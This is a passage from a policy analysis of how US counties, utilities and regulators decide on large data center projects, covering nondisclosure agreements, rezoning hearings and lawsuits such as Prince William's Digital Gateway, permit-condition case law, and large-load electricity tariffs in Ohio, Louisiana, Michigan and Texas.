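Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, argues that communities that don't want data centers should zone against them before a project comes. Her advice is more practical now than it was in 2023, when few rural counties had considered the possibility. A county can ban data centers or limit their noise without knowing who might apply, but setting a sensible limit on water or power is much harder if the county doesn't know that a company has already asked for several hundred megawatts.

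Secrecy weakens discretionary review in a different way, by leaving residents too little time to study the plans. Hearings are useful partly because neighbors know things that officials don't, but if staff have negotiated for two years and residents get three weeks, residents can do little except object. Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when an official has a personal interest in the land.

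### Do the reasons fit what officials hide?

Secrecy can help companies keep land prices down. Neila Wilson, a data center executive at Visa, told an industry conference that the price rises "exponentially" once a seller knows who the buyer is. Suppose the invented campus needs 300 acres of farmland worth $10,000 an acre, and informed sellers would hold out for $60,000, a price that one Mason County family accepted without knowing what the land was for. Secrecy would save the developer $15 million, or about 0.4 percent of the $3.6 billion cost of the Rapides Parish campus, which will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase.

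The saving comes at the sellers' expense, and some of them might refuse to sell at any price if they knew the buyer's plans. The Mason County family asked to get out of its contract after learning that the buyer planned a data center. In Project Blue, the seller was Pima County, so the county had agreed to hide information that might have raised the value of its own land. This reason for secrecy no longer applies once the developer has signed its options, and it never justifies hiding how much water a campus will use.

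Trade secrets can justify keeping information confidential for longer, but they justify withholding less of it. A company may not want rivals to know how it arranges or cools its servers, and its total power demand might help them estimate its computing capacity. But a utility and its regulators need that total, and Project Blue's demand of 286 megawatts appeared in a public filing within months of the land vote. Data center operators in several states have nevertheless argued successfully that NDAs should cover their water and power use, according to *How to Rein in Big Tech's Secret Data Center Deals* (Garofalo, 2025), a policy brief from an advocacy group that wants to ban such agreements.

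Of the reasons for secrecy, rivalry between sites most clearly sets the company's interest against the county's. Bourgeois says a company comparing several states doesn't want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering. Uptime Intelligence's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026), an industry analysis, acknowledges that NDAs can help developers play one location off against another. If a developer tells the invented county that a neighbor has offered a bigger tax break, the county cannot check the claim. A single county may still gain if secrecy keeps other bidders away, but secrecy probably makes counties as a group pay more for the same campus.

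Wes Cummins, whose company Applied Digital is building the Rapides Parish campus, gives securities law as his main reason for using NDAs. Plans for a new campus can affect a listed company's share price, and an NDA warns officials not to trade on that information. Preventing insider trading is a good reason to restrict private tips but a weak reason to keep the public uninformed for long, because the risk ends when everyone has the information.

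Officials also say that without an NDA they would learn nothing, which is partly true. Craig High, a township supervisor in Pennsylvania, refused to sign one, never met the company, and found out months later that it was planning a data center. But Bourgeois goes too far when she says that her agency's work "just doesn't happen" without NDAs. West Feliciana Parish, in her state, is getting a $10 billion data center without them. Its government posted the land appraisals, the power and water agreements and the signed deal on its website. Residents can see what the parish agreed to, but they still worry about noise and water, so openness did not remove the opposition.

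### Bans and company pledges

In March 2026, Microsoft became the first large technology company to announce that it would stop using NDAs with local governments where it builds data centers. At an Ohio legislative hearing a few months later, representatives of Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise, Bisnow reported. Some developers also want to end the practice but cannot name their tenants because of NDAs they signed with those companies.

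In August 2026 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred the agencies he oversees from signing NDAs on data center projects. His economic development secretary had signed one with Amazon. The ban does not cover the counties and townships that make most land-use decisions. The state House voted 171 to 31 for a bill that would limit a state tax exemption to data centers that pledge not to use NDAs. In August that bill was still in a Senate committee, as was a separate bill to ban public agencies from signing NDAs.

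Bills elsewhere have also stalled. Legislative chambers in New York and Michigan had each passed a ban by late 2025, but none had become law in those states, or in Indiana or Illinois, when the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reviewed them. Type Investigations reports that California has banned such agreements. Local governments can act without a state law. Big Rapids Township in Michigan has forbidden its employees and elected officials to sign NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding.

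The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects to a blanket ban on nondisclosure agreements but is open to limits on their duration and scope. A county could therefore allow a short, narrow agreement.

### A disclosure timeline for the invented campus

The county first has to decide what may stay secret. A closed list of confidential items works better than a phrase like "reasonably should be considered as confidential", because officials can then talk about everything else. The list might include server layouts, security plans and, for a limited time, the company's name and the parcels it wants. It should never include total power and water use once the developer has filed.

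The county also has to decide who may sign an NDA. Tucson's mayor and council members do not sign them, but Lee was told that the city's agreement covered the whole organization, so elected officials were not free to speak even though they had not signed. The invented county could authorize one senior official to sign, require a confidential report to the board within 30 days, and state in the contract that board members may discuss anything outside the closed list.

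Finally, confidentiality has to end at some event. Tucson later adopted a three-year term for its NDAs, AZ Luminaria reported, which is long enough to cover an entire approval. The safest event to choose is the developer's first formal request to any public body, because by-right projects also have to file one. The request could be a site plan, a rezoning application, or an offer to buy county land. The timeline below combines that event with Pima County's limits of 180 and 90 days.

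| Time | Event | What the county publishes | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | The authorized official signs the NDA | The existence of an NDA and its end date | Company, parcels, size and design |
| Month 1 | The board receives a confidential report | Nothing new | The same |
| Month 6 | The NDA ends unless the board votes in public to extend it once, by up to six months | The type of project and its approximate megawatts | Company and parcels, if the developer is still buying options |
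| Month 9 | The developer files its first formal request | Site, developer, any known user, power source, peak megawatts, yearly and peak-day water use, and requested tax breaks | Server layouts and security plans |
| Month 12 | Earliest date for staff approval or a board vote | Staff findings, at least two weeks earlier | The same |

If the developer files in month 3, staff could approve the campus in month 6. A developer without a tenant, such as Beale after Amazon left, can still give maximum figures for power and water use, and the county can make them binding on any future tenant.

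The 90 days between filing and decision need not delay construction, because staff can check the plans during that time. If staff finished immediately and the developer still had to wait the full 90 days, the delay would cost about $24 million, using the earlier assumptions of a $1 billion project value and a 10 percent annual discount rate. The county should therefore start the 90 days when it publishes a complete file, which gives developers who want a quick answer a reason to disclose early.

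## Deciding a project by public hearing and vote

A project that needs a rezoning or a special permit goes to a hearing and a vote after the developer files its request and the county publishes the file. The details vary by state, but most states follow a similar sequence.

### From application to appeal

Suppose the invented county is in Virginia and the developer of the 300-megawatt campus asks it to rezone the farmland. The developer files a site layout with traffic and noise studies. Because the campus would use more than 100 megawatts, a 2026 state law also requires a site assessment. According to Compute Law Blog's *Virginia zoning and land use for AI data centers*, the assessment must examine noise at homes and schools within 500 feet, and the county can require it to cover effects on water, farmland and historic sites too.

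County planners compare the proposal with the comprehensive plan, which shows where the county wants growth, and write a report recommending approval or refusal. The plan is only advisory for private development, but a project that contradicts it is harder to defend, so the developer often asks the board to amend the plan first.

The county must then give notice by advertising a hearing twice in a newspaper, first no more than 28 days before the hearing and again at least 5 days before, and by writing to the owners of neighboring land. The planning commission, usually an appointed body, holds a hearing and makes a recommendation. The elected board holds its own hearing, which also needs notice. Throughout, the developer negotiates with staff and may improve its offer in response to objections. The board then votes.

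Anyone who wants to challenge the decision on the grounds of defective notice has 30 days to sue, so a cautious developer will wait a month before spending heavily.

A Virginia board has the power to rezone land only if the county has followed these steps, as Raphael (2026) explains in the state appeals court opinion *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association*. If the county gets the notice wrong, the vote has no legal effect.

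### What officials may consider

A rezoning is a legislative act, so courts give the board a lot of freedom. Virginia judges uphold a rezoning if its merits are "fairly debatable", meaning that reasonable people could disagree. The state's Court of Appeals applied that test in September 2025 when it upheld a 270-acre rezoning in Prince William County. A board can weigh noise, traffic, water, tax revenue and its own preference for farmland. It should not base its decision on who owns the company, because zoning regulates how people use land.

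In many states, a board has less discretion over special permits. It acts more like a court, applying the criteria in the code to the evidence and explaining its decision in written findings. Testimony that nobody wants the campus is usually not enough to justify a refusal, but an engineer's estimate that the campus would lower the water level in neighbors' wells could be.

Officials need to put their reasons on the record before they vote, because a judge may consider little besides that record. The record in one Prince William lawsuit ran to more than 66,000 pages, but a useful explanation can be short. When Saline Township, Michigan, refused a data center in 2025, its treasurer said the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that the township's fire and emergency services were not ready for it, according to the news site Planet Detroit (2025). A court can check both statements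 against evidence.

### What a board can demand in return

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. A permit condition can break that rule if it makes the owner give up land or money for something unrelated to the project. The Supreme Court has developed the limits on such conditions in four cases.

In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple replace their beach house with a larger one only if they let the public walk across their beach. The agency worried that the larger house would block the view of the ocean from the road. The Supreme Court held that a path along the sand would not fix that problem, and that a permit condition must have an "essential nexus", or logical link, to the harm the project would cause.

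*Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994) also limited how much a city can demand in exchange for a permit. The city wanted the owner of a plumbing supply store to give up land for a floodplain greenway and a bicycle path before she could expand. The Court required the city to show that its demand was roughly proportional to the effects of her particular project.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) extended both tests to demands for money and to cases where an agency refuses a permit because the owner will not agree to a condition. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), which concerned a $23,420 traffic fee for one manufactured home, the Court held that fees set by legislation are not exempt from the tests.

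Suppose trucks for the hypothetical campus would cause 70 percent of the wear on a county road that needs a $6 million rebuild. The county could charge the developer $4.2 million, because the payment would address wear from the trucks and match their share of the total. A demand for $4.2 million toward a high school stadium would fail, since the campus does not create a need for one. Charging the developer for the whole road would satisfy *Nollan* but probably not *Dolan*.

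A noise limit doesn't take land or money, so courts usually judge it more leniently. A published price for extra capacity, such as the $10,000 per megawatt suggested earlier, is legally riskier after *Sheetz*. The county would probably need a study linking the price to the costs that large campuses impose. The Court left open whether a fee on a whole class of projects must be tailored to each one as closely as a condition written for a single project.

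### Virginia's proffers

Virginia boards usually get conditions on a rezoning through proffers, which are written promises that the applicant attaches to its request. Proffers can cover setbacks, screening, noise or cash for public works. Once the board accepts them, they become part of the zoning and bind later owners of the land.

Because proffers are formally voluntary, a developer can offer something the county could not lawfully demand. But if the board refused the campus because its developer would not pay for the stadium, it would in effect be demanding the payment, and the developer could sue under *Koontz*.

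The value of a proffer also depends on whether the county can check it. The developers of the Digital Gateway, a huge campus proposed in Prince William County, promised to limit noise at the edge of residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night. The limits did not apply to construction or to emergency generators during outages. County staff told the board that they could not review the promises because they had no noise expert of their own.

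The developers' own presentation put the sound level of woodland at about 15 decibels. People hear each increase of 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the night limit would be about 16 times as loud:

2^((55 − 15) ÷ 10) = 16

The trial record contained no measurement of the average noise outside the neighbors' homes, so the real increase might have been smaller. But a county can easily measure that noise before it accepts a limit.

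The Digital Gateway developers also submitted revised proffers in the early hours, while residents were still speaking, and staff had no time to vet them thoroughly before the vote. Virginia allows such changes if they do not materially affect the overall proposal. Late changes can be useful because they may respond to what neighbors have just said. A board can accept them and still give staff time to vet them by closing the hearing and voting at a later meeting.

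### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The Digital Gateway would have put up to 37 data centers on about 1,760 acres near Manassas National Battlefield Park. Two companies, QTS and Compass, planned 22 million square feet of buildings there. According to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026), Ann Wheeler, who chaired the county board, saw the project as part of an effort to rely less on taxing homes. The board amended the comprehensive plan in November 2022 to accommodate it, and the developers applied for three rezonings. County staff recommended refusing all three, partly because the developers had not shown exactly where the buildings would stand, and the planning commission agreed.

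The board set its hearing for December 12, 2023. The clerk emailed the required ads to *The Washington Post* on November 20, and the newspaper asked her to confirm the order by 3 p.m. the next day. She did not, so the first ad never ran. The county bought three later ads and kept the hearing date.

| Requirement in December 2023 | What the county did |
|---|---|
| At least six days between the first and second ads | Ran ads on December 2 and 5, three days apart |
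| Hearing at least five days after the second ad | Met this if the December 5 ad counts as the second, but not if the December 9 ad does |
| Draft ordinances open to the public when the ads run | Made the drafts available on December 7, after two of the three ads |

The missed email was only part of the problem. Even if the county had run the ads on November 28 and December 5, as it originally planned, both would have sent readers to an office that did not yet have the drafts.

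Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the board rejected the motion 5 to 3. The board then heard six hours of presentations and more than 17 hours of public comment. A motion to refuse the project tied 4 to 4, and a motion to approve it passed 4 to 3 with one abstention. The meeting lasted 27 hours. Wheeler cast the deciding vote in the last weeks of her term, and another supervisor suggested that the board was rushing so that she could vote before it ended.

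Two groups of neighbors sued within the 30 days. One judge dismissed the first case. Another judge held a five-day trial in the second and voided all three rezonings in August 2025. On March 31, 2026, the Court of Appeals unanimously agreed that the rezonings were void. The county had argued that the neighbors could not challenge the ads because they knew about the hearing and some had spoken at it. The court replied that the ads protect the public at large, so a neighbor the project would harm can still enforce the requirements.

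Raphael acknowledges in the opinion that missing a deadline by one day can undo months of planning. But the legislature had specified exact dates instead of asking for "reasonable notice", which in Kaplow's terms means it chose a rule over a standard. This rule is easy to follow, and the same court has upheld approvals that complied with it. *COA affirms planning commission's authority* (Stephenson, 2026) describes a case about 24 townhomes in which the judges found that the notice met the statute and let the rezoning stand.

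Postponing the hearing to run new ads would have taken about two weeks. Under the earlier assumptions for the invented campus, that delay would cost about $4 million, while losing two and a half years to a lawsuit and then starting again would cost about $220 million. On those figures, postponing is worthwhile if the chance of losing in court is above 2 percent. The Digital Gateway's developers may still have preferred the risk, because they faced a less friendly board in January.

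The county withdrew from the case in April 2026, after spending about $1.6 million on it, and Compass dropped out the same month. QTS withdrew its appeal to the state supreme court on July 2 and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). The 2022 plan amendment remains in place.

In principle, the county could have advertised correctly and voted again. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer for the National Trust for Historic Preservation, which opposed the project in court, argues that public opposition finally ended it, because voters had removed the supervisors who supported it. Her account fits what happened five days after QTS withdrew, when the new board voted 8 to 0 against another campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South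 data center plans*. The board had also learned to be careful about procedure. When a supervisor objected to a last-minute request for postponement, the chair called a ten-minute recess to check the correct steps.

### Saline Township's refusal

Saline Township is a farming community of 2,277 people in Michigan. On September 10, 2025, its board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning 575 acres for a data center that Related Digital wanted to build. Two days later, the landowners and a company affiliated with Related Digital sued.

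They accused the township of exclusionary zoning, or unreasonably shutting out a legitimate land use. Michigan law generally forbids a local government to ban a use completely if there is a demonstrated need and a suitable place for it. The township had an industrial zoning category but had not applied it to any land, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. In their lawsuit, they called the category "mere window dressing".

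The other side also warned that it might ask for damages. Fred Lucas, the township's attorney, told residents that a court had recently ordered a township in northern Michigan to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, an outcome he called rare but possible. The same judgment would cost Saline Township about $22,000 per resident. Even without damages, legal fees could be a burden. Prince William County spent $1.6 million on the Digital Gateway case, or about $3 per resident. The same bill would cost Saline Township about $700 per resident.

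After more than two hours in closed session, the board voted 4 to 1 to settle, with only James Marion, the township supervisor, opposed. Lucas said people should not read the vote as support for the data center, according to WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025). No court decided whether the original refusal was lawful.

The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. Related Digital promised $8 million for fire services, $4 million to preserve farmland and $2 million for community projects such as playgrounds. The total is about 0.2 percent of the project's $7 billion cost. One resident, Tim Bruneau, said the township should have asked for much more or refused to settle. The township probably could not have required playground money as a permit condition, because a data center does not create a need for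 playgrounds, but a developer can offer it to settle a lawsuit.

Residents kept contesting the settlement, and there was a separate dispute over the site's electricity contracts. Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, alleged that the board had not voted on the settlement in public. In early 2026 a judge refused to let her join the case. She and other residents had filed a second lawsuit in January. ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported that a zoning vote that month also blocked a referendum on the project.

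In spring 2026 the board voted 5 to 0 to return the site to agricultural zoning, though an attorney for the township said the project would go ahead regardless, according to The Sun Times News (2026). The vote may have been unwise because it removed an industrial site from the zoning map. Lucas had hoped that having one would protect the township from more claims of exclusionary zoning, though the township can still point to the data center itself if such claims arise.

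Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026) reported that in July the township approved a tax break worth about one-ninth of the $147 million the developer had requested. A resident took that decision to the State Tax Commission in August, and her attorney argued that the township had skipped crucial steps.

Lucas says Saline Township was unusually vulnerable because it lacked industrial land, so other communities may have more room to resist. A small government can reduce this vulnerability by choosing at least one realistic site for data centers and writing requirements for it before anyone applies. It can then refuse a project elsewhere without excluding data centers altogether.

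### Wilmington, Ohio

Amazon proposed a $4 billion data center in Wilmington, Ohio. On July 14, 2026, a federal judge ordered the city to redo key steps of the process before deciding on the site plan (Martinez-Smiley, 2026, *Federal judge*). The city scheduled a new hearing on the affected zoning rules for August 20. An order like this gives opponents more time, but the city can still reach the same decision lawfully.

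In November, leaders of an Ohio city asked voters to rezone four parcels for data centers, and roughly 80 percent rejected all four, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). The Supreme Court allowed votes of this kind in *Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976), a case about another Ohio city, which required voters to approve land-use changes.

When voters reject a rezoning, the owner can still build whatever the existing zoning allows and can usually apply again later. Whether Amazon can still build in Wilmington depends on how much of its site needed the rezoning.

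Massachusetts voters seemed friendlier to housing than the people who spoke at hearings around Boston, but voters in Wilmington overwhelmingly opposed data center development. Officials may therefore be wrong to assume that a hostile audience at a data center hearing is an unrepresentative minority, even if that is true at hearings on apartments.

A referendum brings in people who would never attend a hearing, but they can vote only yes or no. Wilmington's voters, for example, could not ask for quieter fans or a smaller site.

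### The case for hearings

Hearings can bring out information that no general requirement would cover. At the Digital Gateway trial, Cameron Rohrer testified that he lives 130 feet from the rezoned land, that his wife teaches their six children at home, and that the family drinks from a well. Gabrielle Pyle said her autistic son is extremely sensitive to noise. Jeffrey Jensen keeps 25 beehives. The developers had studied how their buildings would look from the battlefield, but nobody had studied the noise or the view for the closest neighborhoods. Weir apologized to the residents of those neighborhoods at the hearing.

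The board approved the project anyway, and Virginia law did not require it to do otherwise. In an earlier case about the same project, the Court of Appeals rejected the argument that supervisors have a legal duty to "listen to and consider" what people say at hearings. Residents have a right to speak, but their influence depends on whether board members want to learn from them or fear losing their votes.

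Discretionary review can also improve a project. Under the settlement in Saline Township, Related Digital can build on only 250 of its 575 acres, must keep noise to 55 decibels and cannot use water for cooling. It must also repair neighbors' wells if its operations dry them out, a provision the township added after its first vote. Residents had raised concerns about water and noise at public meetings, but lawyers negotiated the final terms in private, so the improvements are only partly due to the hearing.

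Such conditions can create other problems. Bruneau pointed out that a data center that avoids evaporative cooling may use more electricity, and a University of Michigan report supports him. A board that negotiates conditions one at a time needs an engineer to explain how each one will affect the rest of the project.

The last argument for a vote is consent. When staff approve a campus by right, residents who object may not know whom to blame, since the officials who wrote the requirements may have left years ago. A recorded vote shows them who decided. Prince William's voters used that knowledge to change their board, although the change would have come too late to stop the Digital Gateway without the lawsuit.

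## Settling who pays for electricity

A county board can approve the hypothetical 300-megawatt campus but cannot supply its electricity. The utility and the regional grid operator decide when the power arrives, and a state utility commission usually decides who pays for the lines and power plants needed to provide it. Like the county, they face a choice between rules and case-by-case review. They can use a large-load tariff, which sets published terms for every customer above a certain size, or a special contract, which sets terms for one customer.

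### What a county can still influence

The law firm ArentFox Schiff points out in *Data Centers and the Limits of Federal Infrastructure Ambition* that a long enough wait for a grid connection stops a project even if the grid operator never formally refuses it. State commissions regulate retail electricity prices, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. A county that wrote an electricity price into its zoning code would probably lose in court.

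The county has more influence over substations and transmission lines. A substation needs land and, in many places, a local permit. Loudoun County's board approved one only after the utility agreed to a date for supplying power to the data center that was running on gas turbines. State commissions normally choose the routes of large transmission lines, but a county can take part in the case and propose, for example, a route along a highway instead of through farms.

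The county has the most control over on-site generators, because it can limit their noise and hours and require a new application if the developer switches to gas turbines. This control matters more as the wait for a grid connection gets longer. *Data center site selection strategy update* (Prisco, 2026) puts that wait at roughly five to seven years in constrained markets and describes on-site generation as moving from a stopgap to a possible long-term source.

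The county could also withhold building permits until the developer shows a signed electricity contract, which would reduce the risk that the developer clears the land but never builds the campus. Prisco already advises developers to get a "will-serve" letter, a utility's written commitment to supply a site, before they commit substantial capital, so a serious developer should have little trouble meeting this condition.

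### From request to connection

AEP Ohio, a utility whose territory includes Columbus, publishes the steps on its page *Data Center Tariff*. A developer that wants 25 megawatts or more must control the site, at least through an option, and state its final demand and how quickly it will reach that level. It then pays a fee for a study, which would be $100,000 for the invented campus.

AEP Ohio aims to finish the study in 45 days, or 60 if the campus needs upgrades to the regional grid. Customers who need the same regional upgrade go into one group. The utility then offers each developer two contracts, and the developer has 60 days to sign. The first requires the developer to repay all construction costs if, before the planned connection date, it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. The second sets the capacity the developer reserves and the minimum it must pay.

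AEP Ohio adds the signed demand to the forecast it sends to PJM, which operates the grid in Ohio and all or part of 12 other states. PJM plans any new regional lines, which take far longer than the paperwork. In a September 2025 presentation to PJM, AEP (2025) expected demand from the new Ohio data centers to begin in 2031, but the utility later projected that at least some would connect by 2030.

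Ohio's state regulator approved the terms once, so a developer who accepts them does not need a separate vote on its contract. Under a special contract, the regulator has to approve each deal.

### The rule: AEP Ohio's tariff

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections in 2023 because it was short of grid capacity. In May 2024 it proposed a tariff that would make data centers pay for 90 to 95 percent of their projected demand for ten years, according to RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*.

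Two coalitions then proposed rival settlements to the state's utility commission (PUCO). Amazon, Google, Microsoft, other energy companies and a manufacturers' group backed one (PUCO, 2025). AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the state's consumer advocate backed the other, which the commission adopted in July 2025, 14 months after the utility applied. So companies and officials bargained over this rule too, but only once, and the consumer advocate represented households. The advocate maintains in *Data Centers in Ohio* (Ohio Consumers' Counsel, 2026) that the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto residential bills.

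The tariff's minimum payment rises with size, from 60 percent of reserved capacity at 25 megawatts to 85 percent at about 117 megawatts and above. Suppose the invented campus reserves 300 megawatts but uses only 180, perhaps because its owner cannot find enough tenants. AEP Ohio would bill it for 255:

300 megawatts × 0.85 = 255 megawatts.

To see who pays for the rest, suppose the utility has built lines and a substation for the full 300 megawatts. They cost $36 million a year, which the utility recovers by charging $120,000 a year for each megawatt it bills. All the dollar figures are invented. According to the law firm Vorys, the 65 percent minimum in the table applied before the new tariff.

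| Minimum payment | Megawatts billed | The campus pays | Cost left for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | $21.6 million | $14.4 million |
| 65 percent | 195 | $23.4 million | $12.6 million |
| 85 percent | 255 | $30.6 million | $5.4 million |
| 100 percent | 300 | $36 million | $0 |

The utility's shareholders may absorb the shortfall at first, but other customers usually pay it once the commission resets prices. If 500,000 customers shared it equally, each would pay about $29 a year without a minimum and $11 with the 85 percent minimum. The cost to a household is therefore small for one half-empty campus, but it would not be for ten.

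The contract lasts up to 12 years, with up to four years for demand to build up and then eight at full capacity. A customer can leave early only after the fifth year at full capacity, and must pay an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges. Three years of the contract remain at that point, so a customer that leaves then pays as much as it would have owed in minimum charges by staying to the end.

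Finally, the customer must show that it can pay. If the invented campus built up as slowly as the tariff allows, its minimum charges over 12 years would total about $332 million. The customer must post a guarantee of half that total, or $166 million, when it signs, unless it has both a strong credit rating and cash of more than ten times the guarantee. A large technology company may not have to post anything, but a small developer might not be able to raise the money.

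The tariff also makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a project. AEP Ohio adds together new facilities at one location, so a developer gains nothing by filing a 300-megawatt campus as 15 data centers of 20 megawatts.

### What happened to the queue

Before the tariff, AEP Ohio cited more than 30,000 megawatts of requests from data centers. When it required a study fee, developers requested studies for about 13,000 megawatts at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. They then signed contracts for 5,642 megawatts, less than a fifth of the original total.

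The first drop is stronger evidence of speculation than the second. A fee of at most $100,000 is trivial for a campus that costs billions, so a developer who would not pay it, or could not show control of a site, was probably not close to building. The second drop could include serious companies that disliked the terms and went to another state, and without a comparison to a similar utility, we can't tell them apart from the speculators.

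The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the starting figure of 30,000 megawatts. Its president said the utility gave that number to the media but never used it as a planning forecast, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If he is right, the tariff did not cut planned construction by anything like 80 percent. But it still gave the utility a better list of customers to plan for. The association adds in *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) that the commission's staff found AEP Ohio had overstated growth and counted some data center demand more than once.

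The tariff has not driven large projects out of Ohio. In October 2026 AEP, the parent company, said that contracted large loads across all its utilities had risen 22 percent to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of one 10.4-gigawatt Ohio campus (Howland 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That campus would reserve almost twice as much power as all the projects that had signed under the tariff by February.

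### The deal: Meta in Richland Parish

Entergy Louisiana negotiated a special contract for Meta's campus in Richland Parish, a rural area in the state's northeast. Unlike AEP Ohio, which delivers power that customers can buy from competing suppliers, Entergy also builds power plants and recovers their cost from its customers. A bad contract could therefore leave its other customers paying for plants as well as power lines.

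At the end of October 2024, Entergy asked the Louisiana Public Service Commission to approve three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion. Meta would help pay for them under a 15-year contract. The application was public, but Entergy kept much of the contract confidential, and residents did not learn that the customer was Meta until December.

Anyone with a stake in the outcome could ask to become a party to the case. Parties could question witnesses and, if they signed a confidentiality agreement, read terms that the public could not. Consumer groups, environmental groups and a group of large industrial customers took part. The commission approved the plants 4 to 1 in August 2025, just under ten months after Entergy applied.

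Opponents objected that Meta's contract lasts only 15 years, while a gas plant can run for 30 or more. If Entergy recovered the $3.2 billion evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would remain when the contract ended. Other customers would lose nothing if Meta renewed or if they needed the power themselves by then. Otherwise, they would have to pay for plants built for Meta. A minimum payment cannot prevent this, because it ends with the contract.

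### The deal: Saline Township

DTE Electric, the utility that will supply the Saline Township campus, got a much faster decision. On October 31, 2025, a few weeks after the township settled the land dispute, DTE asked the Michigan Public Service Commission to approve two contracts, one for power and one for battery storage. The campus would draw about 1.4 gigawatts.

DTE asked the commission to decide without a contested case, the trial-like procedure in which outsiders can demand documents and question witnesses. Michigan law allows this if a change will not raise other customers' costs. DTE published the contracts with large parts blacked out. The commission took comments at an online hearing and approved the contracts, with conditions, on December 18, seven weeks after DTE applied. Dana Nessel, the state's attorney general, who often represents customers in utility cases, asked the commission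 to reopen the decision.

The terms that DTE and the commission made public look strong, so a secret negotiation does not necessarily produce a weak deal. The power contract runs for 19 years, and the customer must pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity it reserves. The invented campus would have to pay for at least 240 megawatts, slightly less than in Ohio but for seven years longer.

However, Nessel's side has the better argument about procedure. The commission could skip the contested case only by concluding that the contracts would not raise anyone else's costs, which was the claim outsiders wanted to test. The commission's staff had access to the full contracts and did check them, but staff can miss errors that a consumer group's own expert might catch if allowed to read the full text.

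### Texas and Senate Bill 6

Texas set much of its rule by statute. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, applies to customers of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show control of a site, post security, and disclose whether they have filed a similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure requirement targets developers who ask several utilities for the same 300 megawatts but intend to build only once.

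The law also lets the grid operator, ERCOT, order emergency cutoffs for large customers that connect after 2025. This protects other customers from blackouts, whereas a minimum payment protects them only from costs.

On June 18, 2026, Texas's utility commission approved a transitional process in which ERCOT evaluates eligible large requests to connect to the grid in batches instead of one at a time, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. Studying them together makes sense because the upgrades one campus needs depend on which nearby projects go ahead.

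When Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the projects seeking connections, he cited about 474 gigawatts of requests still in the queue, roughly 90 percent of them from data centers. That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of about 85 gigawatts, set in 2023. Not all of those data centers can be real, so the fees and disclosures have not yet filtered out the speculative ones. But Utility Dive reported that AEP's Texas utility alone had 36 gigawatts of requests that it said complied with the law and were backed by signed letters of agreement.

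Developers must tell the auditors about their power demand, water use, ownership, public subsidies and plans to limit effects on the community. ArentFox Schiff thinks the audit could result in some projects being redesigned, delayed or refused. If so, Texas will have added discretionary review to its published rule. In a Texas county without zoning power, that review could be the closest equivalent to a public decision on whether to allow a campus there.

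### The federal proceeding

In October 2025 the US energy secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large customers to the transmission system. The resulting proceeding drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

FERC did not write a national rule. On June 18, 2026, it instead ordered each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify its existing terms or propose new ones. Gulstone, Forshay and colleagues (2026), in *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework for Large Loads and Co-Located Generation*, explain that the operators must address five subjects:

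- how they study requests for service
- how they prevent large customers from shifting costs to others
- how they treat data centers built next to power plants
- what service they offer to customers who can reduce their demand
- how they study new power plants meant to serve large customers nearby

FERC left the main questions about retail service to the states, so Ohio's tariff and Michigan's contracts remain state matters. The orders do not cover most of Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's authority, or utilities that belong to no regional operator. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) suggested treating a new commercial or industrial customer as a large load if it needs at least 50 megawatts at a single site, a threshold the invented campus would easily meet.

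In August, FERC (2026) paused the PJM case for 90 days so that PJM and its transmission owners could prepare a proposal. Two months later, it rejected most of a separate PJM plan that would have let PJM cut power to large customers that had not brought matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory.

Grid operators filed the new proposals in mid-November. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM wants to study large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review. Patel (2026), in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*, counted five filings by November 19, while Gayed (2026), in the investor newsletter *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*,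 counts all six. FERC can still reject the proposals, as it rejected PJM's earlier plan. A developer choosing a site today has to allow for different rules in each region.

### Do tariffs protect other customers?

Ohio's tariff protects other customers from much of the cost of unused wires, but it has large gaps. It exempts the 12,219 megawatts of data centers that AEP Ohio had under contract before the tariff took effect, although a pending rate case could change that. The 5,642 megawatts signed afterwards are less than a third of the contracted total.

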